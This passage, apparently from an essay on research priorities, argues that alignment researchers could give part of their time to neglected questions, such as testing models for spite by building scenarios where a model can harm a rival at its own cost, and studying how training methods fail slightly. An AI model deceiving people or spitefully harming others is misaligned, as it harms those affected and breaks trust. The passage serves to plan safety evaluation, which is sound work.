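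Established alignment researchers could probably add the most for the least sacrifice, because they already have years of training and wouldn't need to change jobs. Someone who tests models for deception could use their existing setup to test for spite, by adding scenarios in which a model can hurt a rival but loses something by doing so. Someone who designs training methods could check what happens when those methods fail slightly as well as when they fail completely. If 20 of the 1,000 people in alignment and control gave a fifth of their time to such questions, they would add the equivalent of four full-time researchers to a field of fewer than 50, while taking only 0.4% of the effort from alignment and control.
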